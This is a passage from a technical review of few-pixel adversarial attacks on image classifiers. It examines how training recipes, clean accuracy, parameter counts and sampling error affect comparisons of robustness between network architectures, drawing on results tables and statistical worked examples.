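KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after the attack.

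Both methods allow the attack more pixels in training than in testing. Zhong and Liu trained an 18-layer sTRADES network with different budgets and tested each version with 20 pixels under Sparse-AutoAttack:

| Training budget, as a multiple of 20 pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

The best budget is 120 pixels, more than a tenth of the image. A short attack often picks the wrong pixels, and a larger budget makes it more likely to include the right ones. Other settings matter nearly as much. Training with only the projected gradient gives 41.5% robust accuracy, and training with only the unprojected one gives 39.4%. Redrawing the attack's pixel scores after three stalled steps instead of ten gives 51.7%. These settings change robust accuracy by up to 28 points with no change to the architecture.

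### One architecture under many recipes

Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks that had gone through different kinds of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the name of each training method in brackets:

| Network | Attack used in training | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (GD) | L-infinity | 87.4 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
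| ResNet-18 (PORT) | L-infinity | 84.6 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| WRN-28-10 (DKL) | L-infinity | 92.2 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| WRN-28-10 (DM) | L-infinity | 92.4 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (HAT) | L2 | 90.6 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-18 (PORT) | L2 | 89.8 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| WRN-28-10 (DM) | L2 | 95.2 | 43.1 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| WRN-28-10 (FDA) | L2 | 91.8 | 43.8 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (L1-APGD) | L1 | 80.7 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
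| PreAct ResNet-18 (Fast-EG) | L1 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (sAT) | few-pixel | 84.5 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (sTRADES) | few-pixel | 89.8 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

For sAT and sTRADES, Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each column's pixel budget, and the clean accuracy is that of the 20-pixel network.

At 20 pixels, the networks of ResNet-18 size range from 0.0% to 61.7%. Among the L-infinity-trained networks, the WRN-28-10 has no advantage at 20 pixels, although it has roughly three times as many parameters. The floor effect could be hiding an advantage there, but even at 10 pixels no WRN-28-10 differs from a smaller network by more than 2.4 points.

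Among the L2-trained networks, however, both WRN-28-10 networks beat both smaller ones at every budget, by 8.6 to 13.2 points at 10 pixels. Size may be the reason, but the training recipes also differ. DM adds training images from a diffusion model, FDA relies on strong data augmentation, and neither smaller network was trained with either method. On CIFAR-100, the smaller networks do better. Two L-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks keep 8.5% and 11.6% accuracy with 10 changed pixels, while two WRN-28-10 networks keep 6.1% and 8.0%, despite clean accuracies at least 11 points higher. Because the larger networks' advantage depends on the type of training and the dataset, it is weak evidence for an effect of size.

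Two pairs in the table come closer to isolating the effect of the training attack, because the models in each pair share an architecture and a general training method. With DM on a WRN-28-10, training on L2 instead of L-infinity attacks raises robust accuracy at 10 pixels from 22.6% to 43.1%. With PORT on a ResNet-18, the same change raises it from 25.0% to 30.6% at 10 pixels but lowers it from 6.7% to 4.9% at 20 pixels.

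The smaller networks are not all identical. A PreAct ResNet-18 normalises before each convolution, as ResNet-50V2 does. The sAT and sTRADES networks also use softplus, a smooth activation function, instead of the usual one, which has a sharp corner at zero. These features alone do not make a network robust, because the same PreAct design with softplus scores 0.0% at 20 pixels when sAT uses one attack step instead of 20.

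*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later added the GRS attack to Sparse-AutoAttack, which somewhat lowered robust accuracy after few-pixel training. On a different sample of test images, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 56.3% for sTRADES and from 35.2% to 31.9% for sAT. In the same experiments, the differences due to training are just as clear at a smaller budget of five pixels, where a standard network still classifies some attacked images correctly. At that budget, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack is 5.7% for a standard PreAct ResNet-18, 44.3% for an L-infinity-trained one, 59.7% for an L2-trained ResNet-18 and 72.9% for the sAT network.

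On ImageNet, dense adversarial training helps much less. With 20 pixels, the standard ResNet-50 and the two L-infinity-trained ones discussed earlier differ in accuracy by only about two points under the combined attacks. With 50 pixels, both adversarially trained networks lead by about four points. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so the share of correct answers that survives the attacks improves by more than these differences.

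### Patches reveal missed adversarial images

Zhong and Liu also tested attacks that must place their changes in square patches, and the results imply that the sTRADES and sAT scores above are far too high. Two 3×3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 20 pixels could make the same changes. True robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore cannot exceed robust accuracy against the patches. Yet the sTRADES network's robust accuracy is 46.7% against the patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack, 15 points below its score against scattered pixels. Both tables list a clean accuracy of 89.8%, which suggests that they describe the same network.

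The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Zhong and Liu trained two ResNet-34 networks on it, one with standard training and one with sAT. Against 200 scattered pixels, the standard network's robust accuracy is 0.0% and the sAT network's is 61.2%. The sAT network's robust accuracy falls to 10.0% against two 10×10 patches, which also contain at most 200 pixels. The scattered search therefore missed adversarial images that account for at least 51 points of the sAT network's apparent robustness.

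The cause is probably gradient masking combined with a hard search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on the sAT and sTRADES networks, gradients rank candidate pixels worse than chance and random search seldom places many pixels side by side. A patch attack has far fewer positions to try.

Few-pixel training still seems to help on CIFAR-10, but less than the main table suggests. If the 16.9% for the best L1-trained network is accurate, sTRADES leads it by at most 30 points rather than 45. The upper limit of 46.7% on sTRADES's robust accuracy could fall further under a better attack. In architecture studies that use few-pixel training to escape the floor effect, a difference between two networks might therefore again come from the attack's search rather than the architecture.

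### Why the training attack matters

At 10 and 15 pixels, every L2-trained network in the main table is more robust than every L-infinity-trained one, and at 15 and 20 pixels both L1-trained networks are more robust than all the L2- and L-infinity-trained ones. This is partly because the training attacks differ in how much they can change a single pixel. The L1 attacks could make changes totalling 12, enough to alter all three colour values of four pixels completely. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of at most half the full range in one colour value, and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows about 3%, so only L1 training could include complete changes to a few pixels.

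Training also affects how evenly sensitivity is spread over the image. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. L-infinity training lowers the sum of the absolute input gradients but concentrates them in fewer input values. L2 training does not increase this concentration. In a linear classifier, the lower sum protects against dense attacks, but the concentration gives a few pixels a larger share of the remaining influence.

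Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fit this account. During attacks on CIFAR-10, the pixel effects predicted from gradients had a kurtosis of 24 to 31 for four L-infinity-trained convolutional networks and 11 to 14 for four L2-trained ones, so sensitivity was less concentrated in the L2-trained networks. Each group contained two 18-layer networks and two WRN-28-10 networks, and kurtosis varied much more clearly with the training attack than with network size. This evidence is indirect because gradients predict the effect of a full colour change poorly.

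The same ordering appears under σ-zero, an attack that counts changed colour values instead of pixels. Cinà and colleagues report that the median number of changed values was 32 and 20 for two L1-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 11 and 15 for two networks trained against other norms. But the two L1 methods score almost the same in the main table, at 16.9% and 16.8%, so whether their networks look equally robust may depend on whether the attack counts pixels or colour values.

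### Training with a single attack step

Running 20 attack steps per batch makes training slow. On one graphics processor, sAT took 5 hours and 16 minutes for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 325 hours for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100. Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried a single step to speed up training. At 20 pixels, this lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

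The failure is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand only the weak attack used in training. One sAT network, trained against a one-step, 20-pixel attack, correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but none under Sparse-AutoAttack.

With dense attacks, this kind of overfitting usually comes from changes of the wrong size. To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down in stages. Accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any strength they tried, so the attack failed because it changed the wrong pixels rather than because the changes were the wrong size. Two established remedies for dense attacks, GradAlign and ATTA, also left robust accuracy at 0.0%. With a larger training budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT still scored 0.0%, and its clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

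A second difficulty lies in the loss that training tries to reduce. A small change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful one, and the gradient then jumps. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + M‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4G.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the weights θ₁ and θ₂, and A, M and G are constants of the network. As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first term goes to zero, but the second may not. If an attack can change 120 pixels, two permitted perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in L2 norm, compared with 3.5 under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 1.0 under an L2 limit of 0.5.

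Replacing the one-step attack with a multi-step attack changed the training gradient by an average of 15.8 for single-pixel attacks and less than 0.001 for L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. The type of attack may not be the only reason for this gap, because the networks also differed, and only the one with few-pixel training suffered from catastrophic overfitting.

Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. A trade-off loss mixes the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, which reduces the second and third terms of the bound. Soft labels replace "100% cat" with probabilities spread over several classes. They obtain these labels from self-adaptive training, which averages the network's own earlier predictions. sTRADES already contains a form of both. They also add random pixel changes to the training images before the attack. These are the one-step results on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels,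 as robust accuracy in per cent:

| One-step method | Alone | With random pixel changes | With self-adaptive training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| sTRADES | 31.0 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| sTRADES, KL divergence also guides the attack | 55.4 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

With both additions, the sTRADES network reaches 63.0% after 50 minutes of training, and the 20-step version reaches 65.5% after more than five hours. Soft labels seem to matter most, but the theory doesn't fully explain why. Its theorem covers any soft label, yet ordinary label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of probability from the correct class to the others, left one-step robust accuracy at 0.0%.

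The same additions improve 20-step training on CIFAR-100. Against 10-pixel attacks, robust accuracy rises from 41.6% to 52.8% for sAT and from 50.2% to 55.3% for sTRADES. The two one-step versions reach 52.2% and 52.3%. Clean accuracy for sTRADES falls from 70.9% to 63.8%, so the share of its correct answers that remain correct under attack rises from 71% to 87%.

On the GTSRB traffic signs, the additions reverse the ranking of sTRADES and sAT against 12-pixel attacks. Without the additions, sTRADES scores 67.4% and sAT 43.2%, but with them sAT scores 77.6% and sTRADES 75.2%. All of these tests use attacks that change scattered pixels. Attacks that change a patch of pixels might lower the figures, as they did for the original sAT and sTRADES networks.

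### Augmentation, regularisation and starting weights

Training recipes also differ in settings that don't involve attacks. The comparisons in earlier sections rarely matched all of these settings, and there is less evidence about how the settings affect few-pixel robustness.

**Augmentation.** The random pixel changes in the table above are a form of data augmentation. Their benefit ranges from 0.3 points to almost 16, depending on the rest of the training recipe. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and random erasing, which fills a random rectangle, might also help. But an attacker chooses the most harmful pixels and colours, and resistance to one arrangement of pixels carries over only partly to another. Against a single 5×5 patch, Zhong and Liu's sTRADES network classifies 26.7% of images correctly, while a network trained on such patches classifies 55.9%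 correctly. Both results come from adversarial training, so they don't measure how much random blocks would help.

**Weight decay and pretraining.** *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* found that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, did not concentrate input gradients. This finding does not establish whether weight decay changes the number of pixels an attack needs. Pretraining on a larger dataset could matter more for some architectures than for others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a vision transformer would have done better in their CIFAR-10 tests with pretraining, because transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets without it.

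**Initialisation.** Ben Daya and colleagues trained networks from Gaussian, Xavier and MSRA (also called He) starting weights. They found no discernible relationship between the choice of initialisation and the success of one-pixel attacks. The test was weak because only AlexNet and LeNet-5 trained acceptably with all three on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the attack never succeeded on more than 3.5% of images, too few to show a difference.

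Zhong and colleagues ran four of their smoothed methods three times each with different random seeds. The standard deviations at 20 pixels were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, so for these methods the seed alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several points. Plain sAT seems less stable. The sAT network that Zhong and Liu trained for 15-pixel attacks keeps 37.6% accuracy against them, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured 47.2% at 15 pixels for an sAT network trained with a budget of 120 pixels.

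### When a new recipe changes the ranking of architectures

Early studies found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but the two kinds of network usually had different training recipes. Yutong Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size on ImageNet. After they applied suitable parts of the transformer's recipe to the ResNet, it was about as robust to adversarial attacks. One of the changes was a smoother activation function, which is arguably part of the architecture. They tested dense perturbations and patches, so the result does not directly cover attacks on scattered pixels.

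Zhong and colleagues provide a similar comparison for few-pixel attacks. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a ConvNeXt-T and a Swin-T (a vision transformer) with three one-step methods. All three networks have similar numbers of parameters. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels, in per cent:

| One-step method | PreAct ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
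| sTRADES | 31.0 | 71.0 | 43.2 |
| sTRADES with both additions | 63.0 | 78.6 | 58.9 |

Under sAT, all three networks have robust accuracy at or near zero. Under plain sTRADES, ConvNeXt-T leads the ResNet by 40 points, and the additions reduce this lead to 15.6. Swin-T leads the ResNet by 12.2 points under plain sTRADES but trails it by 4.1 with the additions. A study that used only one of these methods would miss that the transformer's rank relative to the ResNet depends on the training method.

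ConvNeXt-T's remaining lead is much larger than the variation between seeds, so it deserves a follow-up. But ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T kept the training settings of their own CIFAR-10 implementations, so the recipes were not fully matched. Zhong and colleagues therefore credit both the advanced design and careful tuning.

The same problem affects XCiT-S12, a vision transformer and the best L-infinity-trained ImageNet network in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. It still classifies 23.4% of images correctly when the combined attacks change 50 pixels, compared with 6.1% for each of the two L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 networks. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues trained it with a recipe they had developed for robust transformers, so its 17-point lead could come from the architecture, the recipe or both.

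## Clean accuracy, parameter count and sampling error in architecture comparisons

Two networks trained with the same recipe usually differ in clean accuracy and parameter count, and experimenters normally attack only a sample of images on each. Any of these factors can create or hide a difference in measured robustness between architectures. Published results are often detailed enough to calculate the size of these effects.

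### From success rates to robust accuracy

Kotyan and Vargas report attack success rates for seven CIFAR-10 networks whose clean accuracies run from 74% to 95%. Multiplying each clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.1 | 84.7 | 42.8 | 23.8 | 5.7 |
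| DenseNet | 94.5 | 86.0 | 53.9 | 32.1 | 20.8 |
| ResNet | 92.7 | 81.5 | 44.5 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| Network in Network | 90.9 | 74.5 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 9.1 |
| AllConv | 88.5 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 20.3 |
| CapsNet | 79.0 | 62.4 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 34.0 |
| LeNet | 73.6 | 30.9 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

The conversion assumes that the attack covered only correctly classified images. Kotyan and Vargas make a similar calculation for a defended network with a clean accuracy of 47.55% and an attack success rate of 24%. They put its accuracy under attack at 35%, close to the 36% that the conversion gives.

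At one pixel, WideResNet is more robust than CapsNet by 10 points in attack success rate and 22 points in robust accuracy. If the attack had succeeded on 11% of images for CapsNet, as it did for WideResNet, CapsNet's robust accuracy would have been 70%. About 14 of the 22 points therefore come from CapsNet's lower clean accuracy and 8 from the attack's higher success rate against it. At ten pixels, CapsNet is more robust by 37 points in attack success rate and 28 points in robust accuracy.

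The ranking of some closely matched architectures depends on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by robust accuracy. With three pixels, the attack succeeds less often on CapsNet than on DenseNet (37% against 43%), but DenseNet has the higher robust accuracy. With one pixel, AllConv and WideResNet tie on success rate, but AllConv's robust accuracy is six percentage points lower.

The link between clean accuracy and vulnerability also changes with the pixel budget. At one pixel, the two least accurate networks are the easiest to fool. At ten pixels, the attack succeeds least often on CapsNet and AllConv, which are among the three least accurate. It succeeds more often on WideResNet, the most accurate, than on any other network except LeNet. A correction for accuracy that suited one budget would therefore be wrong for the other.

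### Which images to attack

Experimenters usually attack the images that each network classifies correctly, so a more accurate network faces more images, and the extra ones are probably hard. Suppose a test set has 750 easy and 250 hard images, and an attack breaks 10% of the easy and 60% of the hard ones on either network:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images classified correctly | 750 | 750 |
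| Hard images classified correctly | 200 | 50 |
| Correct images broken by the attack | 195 | 105 |
| Success rate on its own correct images | 20.5% | 13.1% |
| Success rate on the 800 shared images | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 75.5% | 69.5% |

In this invented case, the two networks are equally easy to fool on images of the same difficulty. The attack succeeds more often against A because A correctly classifies 150 hard images that B gets wrong. Attacking only the images that both networks classify correctly removes this false difference, but also discards most of the hard images, where real differences between architectures may be largest.

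The shared set, meaning the images that every network classifies correctly, depends on which networks are compared, and the least accurate network has the most influence on it. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Dong Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran dense attacks on 18 ImageNet networks, first using the images out of 1,000 that each network classified correctly, then using the 327 that all 18 did. Judging by the networks' published accuracies, those 327 were about 40% of the images classified correctly by NASNet, the most accurate network, and about 79% of those classified correctly by the smallest MobileNet. The overall trends were the same in both cases. Juraev and colleagues used only shared images.

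The choice of images matters less when networks have similar accuracy. Shirian and colleagues attacked the images each network classified correctly, which on CIFAR-10 meant 9,497 for a ResNet-18 and 9,478 for a WRN-28-10. Because the test set has 10,000 images, those two sets must share at least 8,975. If an attack succeeded on 30% of the WRN-28-10's images, including every image outside the shared set, counting only the shared images would lower the rate only to 26%. On CIFAR-100, the sets contain 7,592 and 8,212 images and could share as few as 5,804, so the choice of images could have a much larger effect.

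Even for a single architecture, the set of correctly classified images changes from one training run to the next. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the data and the augmentation. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs. When a network classifies such an image correctly, its margin is probably small, and an attacker may need only a slight change to the image to make it misclassify.

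### Confidence and the scale of the scores

Su and colleagues suggested that differences in confidence explain why their three networks ranked differently on two sets of images. Confidence is the probability that a network assigns to its answer, and networks compute it from their scores with the softmax function:

probability of class c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes i. The temperature T is normally 1. Changing it after training changes every probability but never changes which class comes first. For scores of 3, 2 and 0:

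| Temperature | Margin after rescaling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 98% |

All three versions of the network give the same answer to every image, altered or not, so exactly the same few-pixel changes fool them.

Raw margins are not comparable between architectures. Dong Su and colleagues ran an attack that had to make the wrong class win by a score gap of 40. It almost never succeeded on a MobileNet, even though that network was among the most vulnerable they tested, judged by the size of the perturbation needed. They explain that networks differ in the range of their scores, so a fixed gap is harder to reach on some than on others.

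Rescaling can still affect an attack's search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how an extreme temperature at test time can disrupt an attack without changing the predictions. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores above become 300, 200 and 0. A computer then rounds the confidence to 100%, and the gradient of the usual loss practically vanishes. Sparse-RS would be unaffected, since it checks only whether the margin has fallen, and rescaling preserves the order of margins. But a rule that stops the attack at 90% confidence in the target class, like the one Su and colleagues used in their first test, depends on the scale.

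Setting the temperature during training is different because it changes the weights the network learns. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high training temperatures gave strong robustness against untargeted gradient attacks. The result could reflect real robustness or weaker gradients, and testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help to tell which.

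### Adjusting for clean accuracy

If one network is more accurate because it had more training data, the extra data is a confound, and a fair comparison of architectures should remove its influence. If the network is more accurate because of its architecture, accuracy is a mediator, a step on the path from architecture to robustness. Controlling for accuracy then removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

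An engineer choosing between two designs wants the total effect, which is the change in robust accuracy when the design changes and the training recipe stays the same, including any gain that comes through clean accuracy. A researcher who wants to know whether skip connections make correct answers harder to overturn needs the effect at equal clean accuracy.

The two effects can point in different directions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, gave several networks the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and then attacked them with 100 steps of a dense L-infinity attack of size 8/255. The RobNets are designs that they found by an automated search over ways of connecting layers. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

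| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 45.10% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 79.15% | 45.35% | 57.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 46.90% | 54.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 47.46% | 57.4% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 49.24% | 62.7% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.69% | 50.26% | 58.7% |
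| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 52.57% | 63.5% |

Replacing the ResNet-18 with the larger WRN-28-10 raises robust accuracy by 1.8 points overall. A smaller share of the WRN-28-10's correct answers survives attack, but its higher clean accuracy more than makes up for this. DenseNet-121 and RobNet-free have almost equal clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the 5.1-point difference in their robust accuracy.

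Dividing by clean accuracy does not fully measure the effect at equal accuracy, because the surviving shares still refer to different images. Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy is better, but it can introduce a difference in training recipe. If a researcher picks an old and a new design from a public collection because their clean accuracies match, the old design probably needed a better recipe to keep up. Training both networks until they reach the same accuracy, as Cheng and Hu did on MNIST, avoids mixing recipes but lets the length of training vary.

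Clean accuracy also varies a good deal within a single architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that adversarially trained networks have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Adjusting for accuracy across networks with different kinds of training may therefore mostly mean adjusting for the training.

Dong Su and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy reduces robustness. In their fit, when the classification error halved, the L-infinity perturbation an attack needed fell by about 0.02, roughly 60% of AlexNet's figure. But they fitted this line to six networks chosen from the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other beats on both accuracy and robustness. Robustness always falls as accuracy rises along such a frontier, because a network that another beats on both measures is excluded. Other networks need not follow the line. The MobileNet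 mentioned above, for example, is vulnerable even though its clean accuracy is just 59.1%.

### Counting parameters

A convolutional layer has

filter height × filter width × input channels × output channels

weights, plus one bias (an added constant) per output channel. A 3×3 layer from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights. Doubling the width of the whole network doubles both channel counts, so the layer then has 147,456 weights, four times as many. The first layer is an exception because a colour image always has three channels, so its weights only double, from 1,728 to 3,456.

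In a fully connected layer the count is simply inputs × outputs. VGG-16 for ImageNet ends its convolutions with a 7×7 map of 512 channels, or 25,088 values, and three fully connected layers follow:

- 25,088 × 4,096 gives about 102.8 million weights.
- 4,096 × 4,096 gives about 16.8 million.
- 4,096 × 1,000 gives about 4.1 million.

Together these layers hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters. On a 32×32 image the same convolutions end in a 1×1 map with 512 values, so the first fully connected layer shrinks to a forty-ninth of its size. Researchers who adapt VGG-16 to CIFAR-10 also choose different hidden layers:

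| Version of VGG-16 | Convolutions (millions) | Fully connected (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4,096 hidden units | 14.7 | 123.6 | 138.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 hidden units | 14.7 | 18.9 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,048 hidden units (Su and colleagues) | 14.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, output layer only | 14.7 | 0.005 | 14.7 |

The second row matches the 33.6 million parameters that Ben Daya and colleagues report for their VGG-16. All four networks process a changed pixel through convolutions of the same shape, but they would be far apart on a plot of robustness against parameter count.

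Based on the layer lists of Su and colleagues, AllConv has about 1.4 million parameters and Network in Network has about 2.7 million. Network in Network was the middle-sized of the three networks but the easiest to fool with one pixel on the original CIFAR-10 images, so vulnerability did not steadily rise or fall with size.

### Matching by parameters, computation or accuracy

Two networks with equal parameter counts can need very different amounts of computation. A convolution reuses its weights at every position, so the number of multiplications is the number of weights times the number of output positions. The second layer of VGG-16 has 36,864 weights and performs about 1.85 billion multiplications on a 224×224 image. The first fully connected layer has almost 2,800 times as many weights but performs only 0.1 billion multiplications. The three fully connected layers account for 89% of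 the network's parameters but less than 1% of its multiplications.

Matching models by parameter count is appropriate when memory is limited, and matching by computation is appropriate when running time is limited, but neither ensures equal clean accuracy. In the results of Guo and colleagues, RobNet-large has almost as many parameters as DenseNet-121. Its robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher, but its clean accuracy is four points lower. ResNet-18 has nearly the same clean accuracy as RobNet-large but 62% more parameters, and RobNet-large's robust accuracy is 4.1 points higher. The apparent benefit of the RobNet design is therefore more than twice as large when the comparison is with ResNet-18 instead of DenseNet-121. WRN-28-10 and RobNet-large-v2 are the closest match in both size and clean accuracy, and RobNet-large-v2 has 3.4 points higher robust accuracy.

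Guo and colleagues also sampled 100 designs with a small number of convolutions, 100 with a medium number and 100 with a large number, and compared designs within each group. In the small and medium groups, robust accuracy tended to be higher when more of the convolutions were on direct connections between neighbouring nodes than on connections that skipped ahead. The pattern was not obvious in the large group. This comparison separates layout from size better than a table of well-known networks does, but the designs inherited their weights from one shared network and were trained for only three more passes through the data. The attacks were also dense, so the pattern might differ for few-pixel attacks.

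Guo and colleagues conclude that DenseNet-121 is more robust than WRN-28-10, although it has less than a fifth of the parameters. Their accuracies differ by 0.56 points. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about 0.7 points if we treat the samples as independent. WRN-28-10's extra parameters brought no visible benefit, but the difference is too small to establish that DenseNet-121 is more robust.

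### Sampling error

An attack on a few hundred images estimates the success rate on all similar images. If the true rates for two networks are p₁ and p₂, and the experimenter attacks n images on each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ],

with the measured rates in place of the true ones. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated experiments. Su and colleagues attacked 500 original CIFAR-10 images per network, which gives:

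| Comparison | Difference in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Network in Network (35.2%) and VGG16 (31.4%) | 3.8 points | −2.0 to 9.6 |
| VGG16 (31.4%) and AllConv (22.6%) | 8.8 points | 3.3 to 14.3 |
| Network in Network (35.2%) and AllConv (22.6%) | 12.6 points | 7.0 to 18.2 |

The first interval includes zero, so the data do not distinguish Network in Network from VGG16. AllConv was less vulnerable to this attack than either, and the choice of images is unlikely to explain the difference.

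An experimenter can work out the necessary sample before starting. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of images per network is

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 30% and 40%, p̄ is 0.35 and the formula gives (1.32 + 0.56)² / 0.01, or about 356 images once the terms are carried to more decimal places. Smaller differences need far more:

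| True success rates | Images needed per network |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,380 |
| 30% and 32% | about 8,400 |

Kotyan and Vargas use 100 images per network, which gives about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40%. To allow for sampling variation, they treat all results within five percentage points of the lowest success rate as equally good. They then count how often each network falls within that range, and on that basis call CapsNet and AllConv the most robust. Five points is too narrow, because with 100 images per network the 95% interval for the difference between two success rates extends about 8 points either side when both rates are near 10%, and about 14 points when they are near 50%.

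Their repeated experiment lets us check how reliable the figures are. The one-pixel attack fooled the ResNet on 12 of 100 images in the first table and on 29% in the second. Using Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for small samples, the 95% intervals are 7% to 20% and 21% to 38%, which do not overlap. Two random samples would differ this much by chance only about three times in a thousand. Even allowing for ResNet having the largest jump of the seven networks, the random choice of images is unlikely to explain the difference if the attack was otherwise the same.

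The one-pixel rates rose on all seven networks, which suggests a common cause. If each experiment used the same images for all the networks, the second set may have contained a larger share of vulnerable images. The search may also have worked better in the second experiment, since CMA-ES had probably missed many vulnerable images in the first. A confidence interval for the images accounts for neither possibility.

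The reversal in ranking between CapsNet and WideResNet from one-pixel to ten-pixel attacks seems to be real for these two trained networks. The ten-pixel gap of 37 points is far beyond sampling error. The one-pixel gap was 10 points in the first table, with an interval from about zero to 20, and 9 points in the second. If the image sets were separate, pooling the two gives a gap of 9.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 17.3. However, the searches behind the two CapsNet rows may have differed.

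### Paired tests on shared images

The formulas above treat the two networks' results as independent. If both networks face the same images, a paired test can detect smaller differences, because some images are easy to break on almost any network and others are hard. Suppose an attack on 500 shared images has these results:

| | Broken on B | Not broken on B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken on A | 130 | 20 |
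| Not broken on A | 45 | 305 |

The success rates are 30% for A and 35% for B. With the unpaired formula, the interval for the 5-point difference is −0.8 to 10.8 points, which includes zero. McNemar's test excludes the 435 images on which the networks agree and uses only the other 65, which split 45 to 20. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if either outcome were equally likely for each of those images (p ≈ 0.002). The paired interval for the difference is 1.9 to 8.1 points.

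Readers cannot run this test from two success rates, because they also need to know how many images the attack succeeded on for one network but not the other. Publishing the result for each image would let them run it and compare networks on any shared set of images they choose.

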